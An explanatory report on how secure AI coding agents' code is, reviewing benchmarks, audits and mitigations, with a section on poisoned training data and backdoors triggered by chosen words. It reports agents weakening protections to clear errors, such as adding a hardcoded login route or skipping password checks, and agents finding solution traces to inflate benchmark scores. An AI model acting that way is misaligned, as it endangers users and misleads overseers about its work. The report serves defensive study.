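# Using AI systems to write secure code and filter poisoned or low-quality training data

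## Secure code, bad training data and how errors are counted

A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. Source code is text, so these models can also write software and search human-written software for faults. The aim is software free of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner does not want. Engineers also use a language model, or a smaller relative of one, to score the documents in a new model's training set, so that they can keep out examples that would make the new model worse or make it misbehave at an attacker's signal.

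When a model writes secure code or filters training data, it writes or judges far more items than people can check. An adversary may also have written some of what it reads, such as a web page that ends up in a training set or a comment inside a code file. The model's verdict on whether a function is safe or a document is harmless therefore deserves much more trust when evidence from outside the model supports it. For code, that evidence can be a test, a working attack or a machine-checked proof.

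The large volume of AI-written code is recent. Coding agents, language models that read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, became a distinct kind of tool only in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of agents, such as a credit as co-author of a change, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted one by 21 February 2026. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a much lower figure from that spring, with 59% using agents at work at any frequency, up from 31% in 2025. Differences in who answered the surveys probably explain a good part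 of the gap, since a few months' growth can hardly explain all of it.

The share of code that agents write is harder to measure. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers attributed on average about 47% of their previous month's code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. These figures are rough and add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive gave that figure in April for code generated by AI and approved by engineers. GitHub counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of those opened in September 2026 began with an agent's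 draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub considers this share a minimum because it includes only agents the company could detect.

A person is still supposed to review each of these changes. Rojas notes that agents' pull requests go through the same approval process as anyone else's, but more often touch several files (87%, against 79% for other pull requests), so reviewers have more to read. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) go further and call review of generated code "largely infeasible" at the present volume. The two accounts are compatible, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it closely.

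### A vulnerability and its repair

Suppose an online shop has a page where a customer types a name and sees the orders under that name. The shop keeps its orders in a database, and the program fetches them with a command in SQL, the language that most such databases use. A hurried programmer, or a model, might build the command by pasting the customer's input into the middle of it:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
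database.execute(query)
```

If the visitor types Smith, the command ends in `customer = 'Smith'` and the database returns Smith's orders. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest of the input becomes part of the command, which now ends in `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`. Because `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns everybody's orders. The database ran the command correctly, and the fault is in the program, which let data be treated as an instruction.

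The repair takes one line:

```
database.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

Here the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure before it reads the name, so nothing the visitor types can change that structure. It treats the attacker's string as a name and finds no customer who has it.

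Security people call this fault SQL injection. It is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of fault types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each numbered type is a weakness class. A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability in one product. If thousands of shops ran this program and a researcher reported the flaw, it would get its own CVE, and the entry would list CWE-89 as the class. The distinction matters for reading statistics, because a tool may be good at one weakness class and poor at another. Injection has a recognisable pattern in the code, but a missing permission check often doesn't, because the fault is an omitted line.

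### How to show that code is at fault

A functional test checks whether a program does what its owner asked for. For the shop, it might look up Smith and compare the result with Smith's actual orders. Both versions of the code pass. A tester who happened to try O'Brien would catch the vulnerable version, because the apostrophe closes the name early and the database rejects the command. A security test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack works. Here, it sends `' OR '1'='1` and looks for other people's orders in the reply. Only the repaired version passes this test.

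Sun and colleagues measured agents' code this way. They gave each agent 96 tasks that required writing the server side of a web application, then ran functional tests and ready-made attacks on the result. Some attacks used only the application's public interface, such as sending an SQL injection and watching for leaked records. Others inspected the application's stored data to see whether it kept passwords in plain text. Each attack targeted a particular class of weakness, so a successful attack confirmed a vulnerability of that class.

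A failed attack confirms much less. A test tries a limited number of inputs, and the one that works may not be among them. The code may also have a different kind of fault. On the repaired shop page, for example, any visitor who types Smith's name can read Smith's orders because the program never checks the visitor's identity, but the page would still pass an injection test. A score on security tests is therefore an upper bound on how secure the code is.

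Researchers usually report a joint pass rate, which is the share of tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests. Counting security alone would reward useless code, because a program that returns no data can't leak any.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A common method marks every value that comes from outside the program as suspect and tracks it from variable to variable. If a suspect value reaches a database command without safe handling on the way, the tool raises a warning. This would catch the pasted query, and it works on parts of the program that no test exercises. But the analysis is approximate, so the tool may well warn about a query that the attack could not exploit because an earlier line restricted its input to letters.

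Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. It suits C and C++ programs, which can read or write past the end of a block of memory, because such errors often cause a crash that a machine can detect. Fuzzing is a poor way to discover that a stranger can read a customer's orders, because the program doesn't crash when it displays them.

A proof of concept is a working input or script that shows an attacker can trigger a vulnerability, which a warning or crash alone does not establish. For the shop, it is the attacker's string. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a guide to AI in cyber defence from an industry body of AI developers, describes using a model to write the code that feeds inputs to the program under test and, when something breaks, to write a proof of concept to confirm or reject the finding. Anyone can rerun the script, so the result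 does not depend on the model's reliability or explanation, provided that the script attacks the real program and the harm is real. If nobody produces a proof of concept, the finding remains unresolved, because the fault may be imaginary or the person or model that tried to exploit it may not have been skilled enough.

### What makes a training example bad

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely. Much of the text comes from the public web, and it includes a lot of public code. People read almost none of it. Developers then fine-tune the model on far fewer examples, which they have chosen or commissioned. Each example is often a request with a good answer. Fine-tuning can also turn a general model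 into a specialist, such as a detector of vulnerable code, using examples labeled with the right answers.

An example can be bad because it is low quality. Web text contains spam, garbled pages and repeated menus, as well as old programming tutorials that teach the pasted query. Such examples are very common, and the people who wrote them meant no harm to any model. An example can also have a label error, which means that the answer attached to it is wrong, even though the text itself may be good. For instance, someone building a vulnerability detector might include the pasted query and mistakenly mark it as safe.

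In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places examples in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of such attacks. In a crude attack, the attacker flips labels, which lowers the model's performance generally. In a subtler one, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, without changing the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing. The attacker needs a way into the training set, but for pretraining, publishing a page that a web crawler will collect may be enough.

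The same few lines of code could fall under any of these headings. A tutorial that contains the pasted query may date from a time when programmers were less careful. It may also be one of several hundred that an attacker wrote, all of which use the pasted query only in programs that load one particular software library, so that a model trained on them writes safe code everywhere else. The page alone may not show which it is. Accidental faults are not disguised, and a filter can exploit their regularities, since spam, for example, tends to look like other spam. An attacker chooses the poisoned example to escape notice, and can test it first on a copy of the filter if one is available.

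Outside checks are also harder to do on data than on code. An engineer can test a suspect function by attacking it, but the effect of a suspect document shows only in a model that has trained on it, and perhaps only when the trigger appears.

### Counting a tool's mistakes

Vulnerability scanners and data filters both either flag an item or let it through, so the same measures apply to both. Recall is the share of bad items that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad. Recall and precision are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly.

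A tool with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. In a program with 10,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, it would flag 45 of the vulnerable functions and about 498 of the 9,950 sound ones.

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 45 out of 543, or about 8%, which means roughly eleven false alarms for each real fault. At 15 minutes per function, reviewing the whole list takes 136 hours, about 125 of them spent on code without faults. Few teams would keep that up, and a team that stops halfway gets well below 90% recall in practice.

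The tool is not especially bad. Vulnerable functions are rare, and a small share of a very large group can easily outnumber a large share of a very small one. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the share of all items that are truly bad, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is 0.5%, as here, precision is 8%. If a vendor tests the same tool on a set in which half the functions are vulnerable, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision rises to about 95%. Both figures are correct, but the buyer can expect only 8% on this program. For even half of its warnings on this program to be genuine, the tool would need a false positive rate of about 0.45%, less than a tenth of its current rate.

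Accuracy, the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly, is even more misleading. The tool above classifies 95% of the functions correctly, while a tool that never flags anything gets 99.5% right.

Errors have different consequences when the items being filtered are training documents. Nobody has to read what a filter discards, so a 5% false positive rate just removes 5% of the good data, which a developer with data to spare may accept. Missed items can be the greater concern. If 5,000 documents in a set of 10 million are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall removes 4,500 and leaves 500, twice the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in one set of experiments. For spam, 90% recall would be a good result, because the harm from spam is roughly proportional to how much of it remains.

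Recall is also hard to measure, because calculating it requires knowing the total number of bad items, which is unknown in a real program or training set. Testers therefore measure recall on collections with known faults, which they planted themselves or took from public records. The result carries over to new material only if the new faults resemble those in the collection. That is often a fair assumption for careless programming. However, an attacker who has read about the filter has a strong incentive to write poison unlike anything in the collection. If the attacker does so, a recall of 90% on the collection is very weak evidence of how much of the new poison the filter will catch.

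## How secure the code that models write is

The first widely quoted figure for the security of AI-written code is from 2021. Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing fragments of code, produce 1,689 programs, and 40% of them contained vulnerabilities, according to *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026). The figure is out of date because Copilot was far weaker than a present-day agent. It also didn't measure how much code was vulnerable in everyday use, even in 2021, because the researchers had written their prompts around known weakness classes.

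Later benchmarks have not produced a more reliable estimate. In 2026, one leading agent has a joint pass rate of 25% on one set of tasks, and another has 87% on a different set. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, and some from how each benchmark measures security.

### What counts as secure

Of the 15 secure-coding benchmarks that Damie and colleagues compare, ten rely on static analysis, one of them alongside a language model's judgement. Static analysis takes little effort and doesn't require getting the generated program to run. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues argue against using it as a grader. Analysers raise false alarms and miss faults, and their detection rates vary so much between weakness classes, languages and frameworks that they miss some classes entirely. A program's score can therefore be too low because of false alarms, or too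 high because the program gets full marks on any class for which the analyser has no rule.

BaxBench has a model write the server side of a web application, runs the result in an isolated environment and sends it attacks that security experts wrote in advance. One task is a calculator that receives an expression such as `3 + 4 - 2` and returns the answer. A program can get the arithmetic right by passing the visitor's text to Python's `eval` function, but `eval` runs any Python expression, and one attack sends it code instead of arithmetic. Another sends `10**10**10`, a calculation large enough to tie up the server.

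Static analysis does still cover code that no test exercises. Vero and colleagues reply that their attacks follow from the application's specification, and so aim at what an outsider can reach. That is fair as far as it goes, but experts can only write the attacks they think of. (The BaxBench team widened its list by studying sample solutions from a model and from people, partly with a commercial analyser.)

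Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) reused an existing collection of tests for their *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Many of the security tests searched the source file for a keyword or an error message, so a vulnerable program could pass them if somebody added the right comment. The team's security experts rewrote the tests, and checked them by pasting every line of the real fix into the vulnerable program as a comment. They rejected any set of security tests that this program passed.

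They found related problems in other benchmarks. A file-deletion test in SALLM, an older benchmark, checked for an expected error message but not whether the protected file was still there. A test in SusVibes, a set of Python tasks, checked for a call to a particular protective function, which code secured in another way might not make.

*DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the grader because a vulnerable program and a secure one can give the same output under attack. For example, when an attacker asks for a file outside the permitted folder, both programs might return nothing, one because it refused the request and the other because it tried to open the file and happened to fail. The grader therefore reads the code and a trace of what the program did. Compared with human labels on 307 test results, about 91% of the passes it gave were correct, and it passed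 about 89% of the results that deserved a pass. It did worse on SQL injection and code injection, but this is weak evidence because there were only five or six cases of each.

The other choice is whether to count security alone. Doing so rewards programs that do nothing or too little. In one task from the benchmark CWEval, a function must store a visitor's preferred languages in the header of a web message. If the visitor's text contains a line break, it could add extra lines to the header. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) shows a solution that blocks this attack by accepting only a single language code, but it also rejects the ordinary value `en-US, en;q=0.9`.

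How far security tests alone overstate a model's success depends on how often its code works. On DualGauge's Python tasks, the agent Codex with the model GPT-5.4 passes all the security tests on 50.7% of tasks but passes both the security and functional tests on 24.3%, so more than half of its "secure" programs don't do their job. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the two figures are nearly the same for the best model, at 25.3% and 25.1%. Nearly all the code there works, and the benchmark counts a security test as failed if it can't run.

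### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, published this benchmark in October 2026. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 have public CVEs, and security experts built the other 35 from faults in their own companies' Java code. For each one the team had the vulnerable project and its repair, and it removed code from the project at three sizes:

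- a function task removes only the functions that contained the fault, 94 lines in the median case;
- a file task removes the whole files, a median of 480 lines;
- a repository task empties a larger part of the project, a median of 2,480 lines.

In each of the resulting 450 tasks, an agent must write the missing code from a specification that describes what the code should do and never mentions security. A careless phrase in the specification could require the vulnerable design or reveal the fix. An agent drafted each specification from the vulnerable project without seeing the fix. A second agent, which ran on the same model but saw the fix, checked the draft clause by clause for both problems, and five human experts then did the same.

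The agent works without internet access and never sees the tests. When it stops, the grading system copies its files into a fresh environment, rebuilds the project and runs the functional tests, then the attacks. The team had already checked the tests and attacks on the original code. The functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, and the attacks had to succeed on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one.

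Each of six models made one attempt at every task, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Joint pass at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

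Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the working solutions were vulnerable. The order at the top means little, because Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6-Sol by only 113 tasks to 111 and its maker's safety filter blocked some of its attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, which might have favoured it, but it ranked in the middle.

The last column counts the vulnerabilities that a model avoided in all three versions of the task. Fable 5 avoided 57 of the 150 at least once but only 18 every time, so a secure answer to one request is weak evidence that the same model will avoid the same vulnerability in the next.

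### Which faults models avoid

The joint pass rate varies more between kinds of weakness than between models. These figures pool all six models and all three sizes.

| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
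| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Server-side request forgery means tricking a server into fetching something for an attacker, and information exposure means returning data the program should have withheld. Both families are small, but the result is unlikely to be luck, since the six models succeeded in only one of their 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks. Even SQL injection, a well-known flaw with a one-line fix, has a joint pass rate of only 19.4%.

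Wu and colleagues explain the order by where the defence has to come from. A memory fault can usually be prevented locally, with a check that a careful programmer would add anyway, such as making sure a list isn't empty before reading its first item. In a task from the image library libheif, five of the six models wrote exactly this check, though the specification didn't require it. Preventing the faults at the bottom of the table depends on a policy about who may see what, and nothing in the function's own code indicates what that policy is.

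A task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, is of this second kind. The agent must write a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's disk. The actual fix limits file access to LocalAI's model folder. All six models wrote a function that reads any file, so an attacker can retrieve the server's list of user accounts.

These tasks are arguably somewhat unfair, since the specification leaves out which files are off limits. A near-zero score on unstated policies partly reflects that omission, and a human programmer who had only that document might well do no better. But people who ask an agent for a feature rarely state such policies either, and no sensible reading of the LocalAI request would let strangers read the server's files.

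In one of the benchmark's failures, an agent worked diligently but still left a security vulnerability in the code. The task is to rebuild part of a Java program that exports its settings as a ZIP archive of YAML files and imports them again. YAML is a text format for settings that allows tags, and a tag can name a Java class for the program to create an object of while it reads the file. Under the specification, each file "is parsed as YAML into a mapping", and the implementer chooses the method.

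Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven neighbouring files, then wrote a 207-line class that loads each file with `new Yaml().load(text)`. The usual build tool needed internet access, so the agent compiled the project another way. It wrote 27 checks of its own, fixed a bug that would have reported a corrupt archive as a successful import of nothing, and submitted the code once 33 checks passed. The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

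The four hidden attacks uploaded archives whose YAML contained tags. Three made the server create a file the attacker chose, and the fourth made it contact a machine the testers controlled. All four worked against Kimi-K3's code because it used the library's default setting, which acts on every tag. Kimi-K3's 33 checks had covered a damaged archive but not a malicious one. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol loaded the same files with the library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects tags, and passed everything. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version did not compile.

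Patir and colleagues favour the view that models have the knowledge to write secure code but fail to use it. In nine of ten DualGauge failures that involved checking input, the program contained a check that missed the actual attack. The TOSSS results fit this view. Damie and colleagues showed models a real function before and after its security repair and asked which they preferred, without mentioning security. GPT-5.4 picked the repaired version 87% of the time in C and C++. However, recognising good code is easier than writing it, and the model may have seen some of those repairs in training. Wu and colleagues suspect that models also lack some knowledge, because the code for most tasks stayed insecure even in a second run that asked for secure code.

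The six models did not all fail on the same tasks. At least one of them produced working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), against 25.1% for the best single model, but none did for the other 56%. All six models produced secure solutions for only 19 tasks, and exactly one model did for 62. Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first model's code would catch more flaws. This may be right, but 44% is the upper limit for choosing among the six solutions. Reaching it would require knowing which solution is secure, and in this study only the hidden attacks revealed that. Part of the gain may also be chance, since each model tried each task once, and six attempts by the same model would presumably also solve more tasks than one.

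### Why another benchmark gives 87%

Al Mamun and Uddin found a much lower rate of vulnerable code on CWEval. They ran the agent Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the benchmark's tasks, five times each. They told it to make sure that its code compiled and behaved as specified, but did not mention security. The code worked in 94.2% of runs, and both worked and was secure in 86.7%. About 8% of the working solutions were therefore vulnerable, against 72% of Fable 5's on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The failures were concentrated in a few tasks, six of which had no secure solution in any of the five runs.

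The two results come from different models, but that can't explain much of the gap, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Al Mamun and Uddin also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model. With a plain request and no agent, it scored 48.6% on the full set of 119 CWEval tasks, almost twice the best score of any frontier model on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

The benchmarks differ most obviously in size. A CWEval solution is a single function of about ten lines, while solutions in the Last Secure Code Benchmark average 155, 1,782 or 4,120 lines, depending on the task size. Within the Last Secure Code Benchmark, however, more code did not mean less security. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks, and no model's rate fell by more than about seven points. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code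 tends to follow the surrounding design, which was vulnerable, whereas an agent building a whole module chooses its own. The dangerous operation is probably easier to overlook in the Last Secure Code Benchmark than in CWEval, and this seems to matter more than the number of lines itself. In a ten-line function, that operation is most of the task. Even the smallest tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark come with a specification of about 250 lines and a project of tens of thousands, so the operation is one detail among many.

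The way tasks were selected widens the gap further. Wu and colleagues ranked 536 suitable public vulnerabilities by the number of files the repair touched, the number of lines it changed and the size of the project. They then took the hardest in each language, while covering every weakness class. They did not use models' failures to pick tasks, but the benchmark's 25% still applies to the hard end of the range. CWEval has the opposite bias. People wrote its tasks by hand to exhibit particular weaknesses, and the tasks have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

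Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. Running one agent on both benchmarks would isolate the model's contribution, and testing on a random sample of the 536 vulnerabilities would show how much the selection affected the results.

### The other benchmarks

BaxBench combines 28 web applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. The best of the eleven models in its paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote programs that both worked and withstood the benchmark's attacks 37% of the time. The attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The method is still more useful than the scores, which are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to present models.

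SusVibes is the benchmark most similar to the Last Secure Code Benchmark. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 features of Python projects that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability, removed each feature and asked agents to write it again (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). One feature is the password check in Django, a popular web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that every response takes about equally long. An agent's version returned immediately, and an attacker could have used the difference in response times to work out which usernames exist. The best of the 2025 models that Zhao and colleagues tested reached a joint pass rate of 12.9%.

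Newer scores come from the security company Endor Labs, which runs a leaderboard on a 200-task version of SusVibes. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the top entry in June 2026 was the agent Cursor with GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% functional and 24.0% joint, while Fable 5 scored 59.8% and 19.0%. In *Agent Security League*, Endor Labs advises allowing two to three points either way, because results vary from run to run.

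Models may also have memorized the projects and their repairs, since both are public. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, reports that some SusVibes scores were inflated because agents had found traces of the solution in their workspace or recalled the project's real repair from training. The gap between functional and joint rates remained after correction. Recall can also introduce vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues' experts audited 120 failed attempts and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

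DualGauge gives the model only a written description, with no existing project and no function names to match. Its 307 tasks cover Python, C++ and JavaScript. GPT-5, the best model without an agent, had a joint pass rate of 14.8% in Python. Codex with GPT-5.4 reached 24.3%, but another agent, OpenHands, reached 9.5% with the same model, so the program around the model strongly affects the result. Many of the failures were unrelated to security. In 14 of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues audited, the computation was sound but the output had the wrong form, often because the description didn't specify one.

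| Benchmark | Tasks | System | Functional | Joint | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | 200 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| DualGauge, Python | 307 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 24.3% | 52% |
| BaxBench (early 2025) | 392 | o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| CWEval | 48 | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 92% |

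Three of the joint rates are within about a point of each other, but they don't all have the same cause. DualGauge's rate is 24% mainly because half the programs don't work. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark and SusVibes, most programs work, but nearly three quarters of the working ones are vulnerable. These two results support each other because different teams built the benchmarks with different tests, though both benchmarks draw their tasks from places where a real project had gone wrong.

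The press often cites a 56% average security pass rate across more than 100 models, from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The report says this rate has not changed in four years. Veracode sells code scanners and graded the code with its own scanner, and its 80 tasks cover only four types of weakness. The rate also measures only security, not whether the code works. At most, it suggests that newer models still produce those four types of weakness.

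### Ordinary work and human programmers

None of these scores measures the share of ordinary AI-written code that is vulnerable. Every task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark and CWEval contains a known hazard, whereas many everyday requests, such as changing the layout of a page, contain none. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in fifty touches code as hazardous as that in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Fable 5 left working but vulnerable code in 66% of that benchmark's tasks, so about 1.3% of all requests would add a vulnerability. A project may take several hundred requests, so it could end up with several vulnerabilities. Nobody seems to know the true share of requests that touch such hazardous code, and without it neither benchmark's score can be converted into a rate for ordinary work.

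An audit of finished applications avoids this difficulty. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for applications that Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written almost entirely (at least 90% of both the changes and the lines). They randomly picked 200 of the web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, and two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining candidates. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of high or critical severity, and found at least one in 91% of the applications.

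The audit also turned up faults that can't appear in a benchmark with a single request per task. In one application the agent had left a note to add password verification later, and the site went live accepting any password. In another it got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password. About 8% of the vulnerabilities came from repairs like this, which removed a visible error by weakening a protection.

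The 91% applies to small public projects, typically built in about a week, and not to code that a company's engineers have reviewed. It also doesn't show that people would have written more secure code. Deng and colleagues list their figures beside those from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security. Broken access control, for instance, affects 64% of their applications and 3.7% of OWASP's. They warn against comparing the two directly because the applications and detection methods differ so much. A fair comparison would need human-written applications of similar size and purpose that had gone through the same audit.

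The benchmarks don't supply a human comparison either. SusVibes comes closest because people originally wrote all of its features, but it includes only features that they implemented insecurely. Their joint pass rate is therefore zero by construction, so an agent's score of 24% doesn't show that it beats human programmers in general. The agent avoided about a quarter of these known human mistakes, but the benchmark omits cases where the human got it right and the agent might not have. A fair comparison would require giving programmers the same specifications, without mentioning security, and running the same hidden attacks on their code.

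## Getting a model to write more secure code

In most of the tests described so far, nobody asked the agent for secure code. A team can start by adding a one-sentence request for it.

### A one-sentence reminder

Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark. They added a sentence to each task asking for an implementation that met the functional requirements and was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

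| Model | Joint pass rate, no reminder | Joint pass rate, reminder | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Three of the models gained between 15.6 and 21.5 points, and their code worked about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain was five tasks, which could be chance. Most tasks still ended without a secure solution. GPT-5.6-Sol did best, but 47% of its working code was still vulnerable, down from 72%.

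The gain also depended on the type of vulnerability. For the three models that responded, joint pass rates reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and the unsafe loading of stored objects, but stayed close to zero on information exposure and server-side request forgery. A reminder can prompt an agent to pick the safe setting of a YAML library, but it contains no information about which of the server's files are private.

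Other experiments found smaller effects. Al Mamun and Uddin asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, for code that was both functional and secure on 48 CWEval tasks, and the share of solutions that were both rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. More solutions were secure (91.2%, up from 87.1%), but fewer worked (88.8%, down from 94.2%). Those tasks left little room for improvement. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report, which found that an instruction to follow security best practice added 1 to 8 points on tasks set in real projects, where there was plenty of room for improvement.

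These experiments used different models, tasks and wording, so it's unclear why one reminder improved results by 20 points and another by five. A reminder is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but a team shouldn't count on the larger gain.

### Writing a threat model first

Kabanov also tested more expensive measures in *Capability Without Security*, a study paid for by Checkmarx, which sells application-security tools. Checkmarx says The Weather Report kept full control over the design and conclusions. Kabanov reran two existing benchmarks, SusVibes and the snippet-based CyberSecEval, on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models. With a plain request, 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

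A threat model is a written statement of what is trusted, who might attack and what counts as a vulnerability. Lagonsin reports that when Kabanov required models to write one before any code, 43% to 49% of the answers were working and secure. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised this to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Setting the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

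For the shop page described earlier, a threat model might note that anyone can type anything into the name field, that the database holds every customer's orders, and that visitors may see only their own. The last point is a policy that isn't in a general reminder, and it covers both the missing identity check and the SQL injection. So a threat model should, in principle, help with the faults that the reminder missed, if the AI model or person writing it gets the policy right.

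Models don't always implement the defences they plan. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model named the exact protection it needed in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. The notes are still useful because a reviewer can turn each line into a test.

Using four to five times as much computing is worthwhile for a login page but not for a change of font. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this distinction and divides the work among four agents. A planner sets out the steps, a coder writes a draft, a security adviser looks for risks in it, and a reviewer checks the final version. If the adviser finds nothing in the task or draft that an attacker could reach, the system skips the rest of the security analysis.

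The agents in MacGen pass each other finished documents instead of sharing a conversation. Yu and colleagues chose this design because of a problem in an earlier system, where a security critic and a functionality critic shared a discussion. After reading the security critic's comments, the functionality critic started making security comments too and missed an ordinary bug, in which the code looked up the full path of a file that did not exist yet and got nothing back. Across six models, MacGen raised the joint pass rate on CWEval by an average of 19.6 points over a plain request. On BaxBench it gained about 10.6 points with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models are old and started from low scores, so a current model would probably gain less.

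### The code already in the project

Most requests concern a project that already contains a lot of code, some of it vulnerable, and agents read that code before writing their own. To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code.

In the 96 web tasks, the agent had to add an application to a project that already held up to five others. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, and the request didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application and checked that both passed the same functional tests. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 points across three agents, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

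The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. For each of 20 known memory-safety faults, the researchers cut out the code that contained the fault and wrote a short description of what that code should do. They then made two copies of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere was safer and one in which it was less safe. In one pair, the copies differed in whether a neighbouring file contained a bounds check, which confirms that a position lies inside a block of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file both times and included the check in its own code only when the file contained it.

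Sun and colleagues scored each attempt by building the project and running an input known to trigger the original fault. Averaged over five models, the share of attempts that built and handled the input without failing was 35.4 percentage points lower in the less safe copy. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 91% in the safer copy and 42% in the less safe one.

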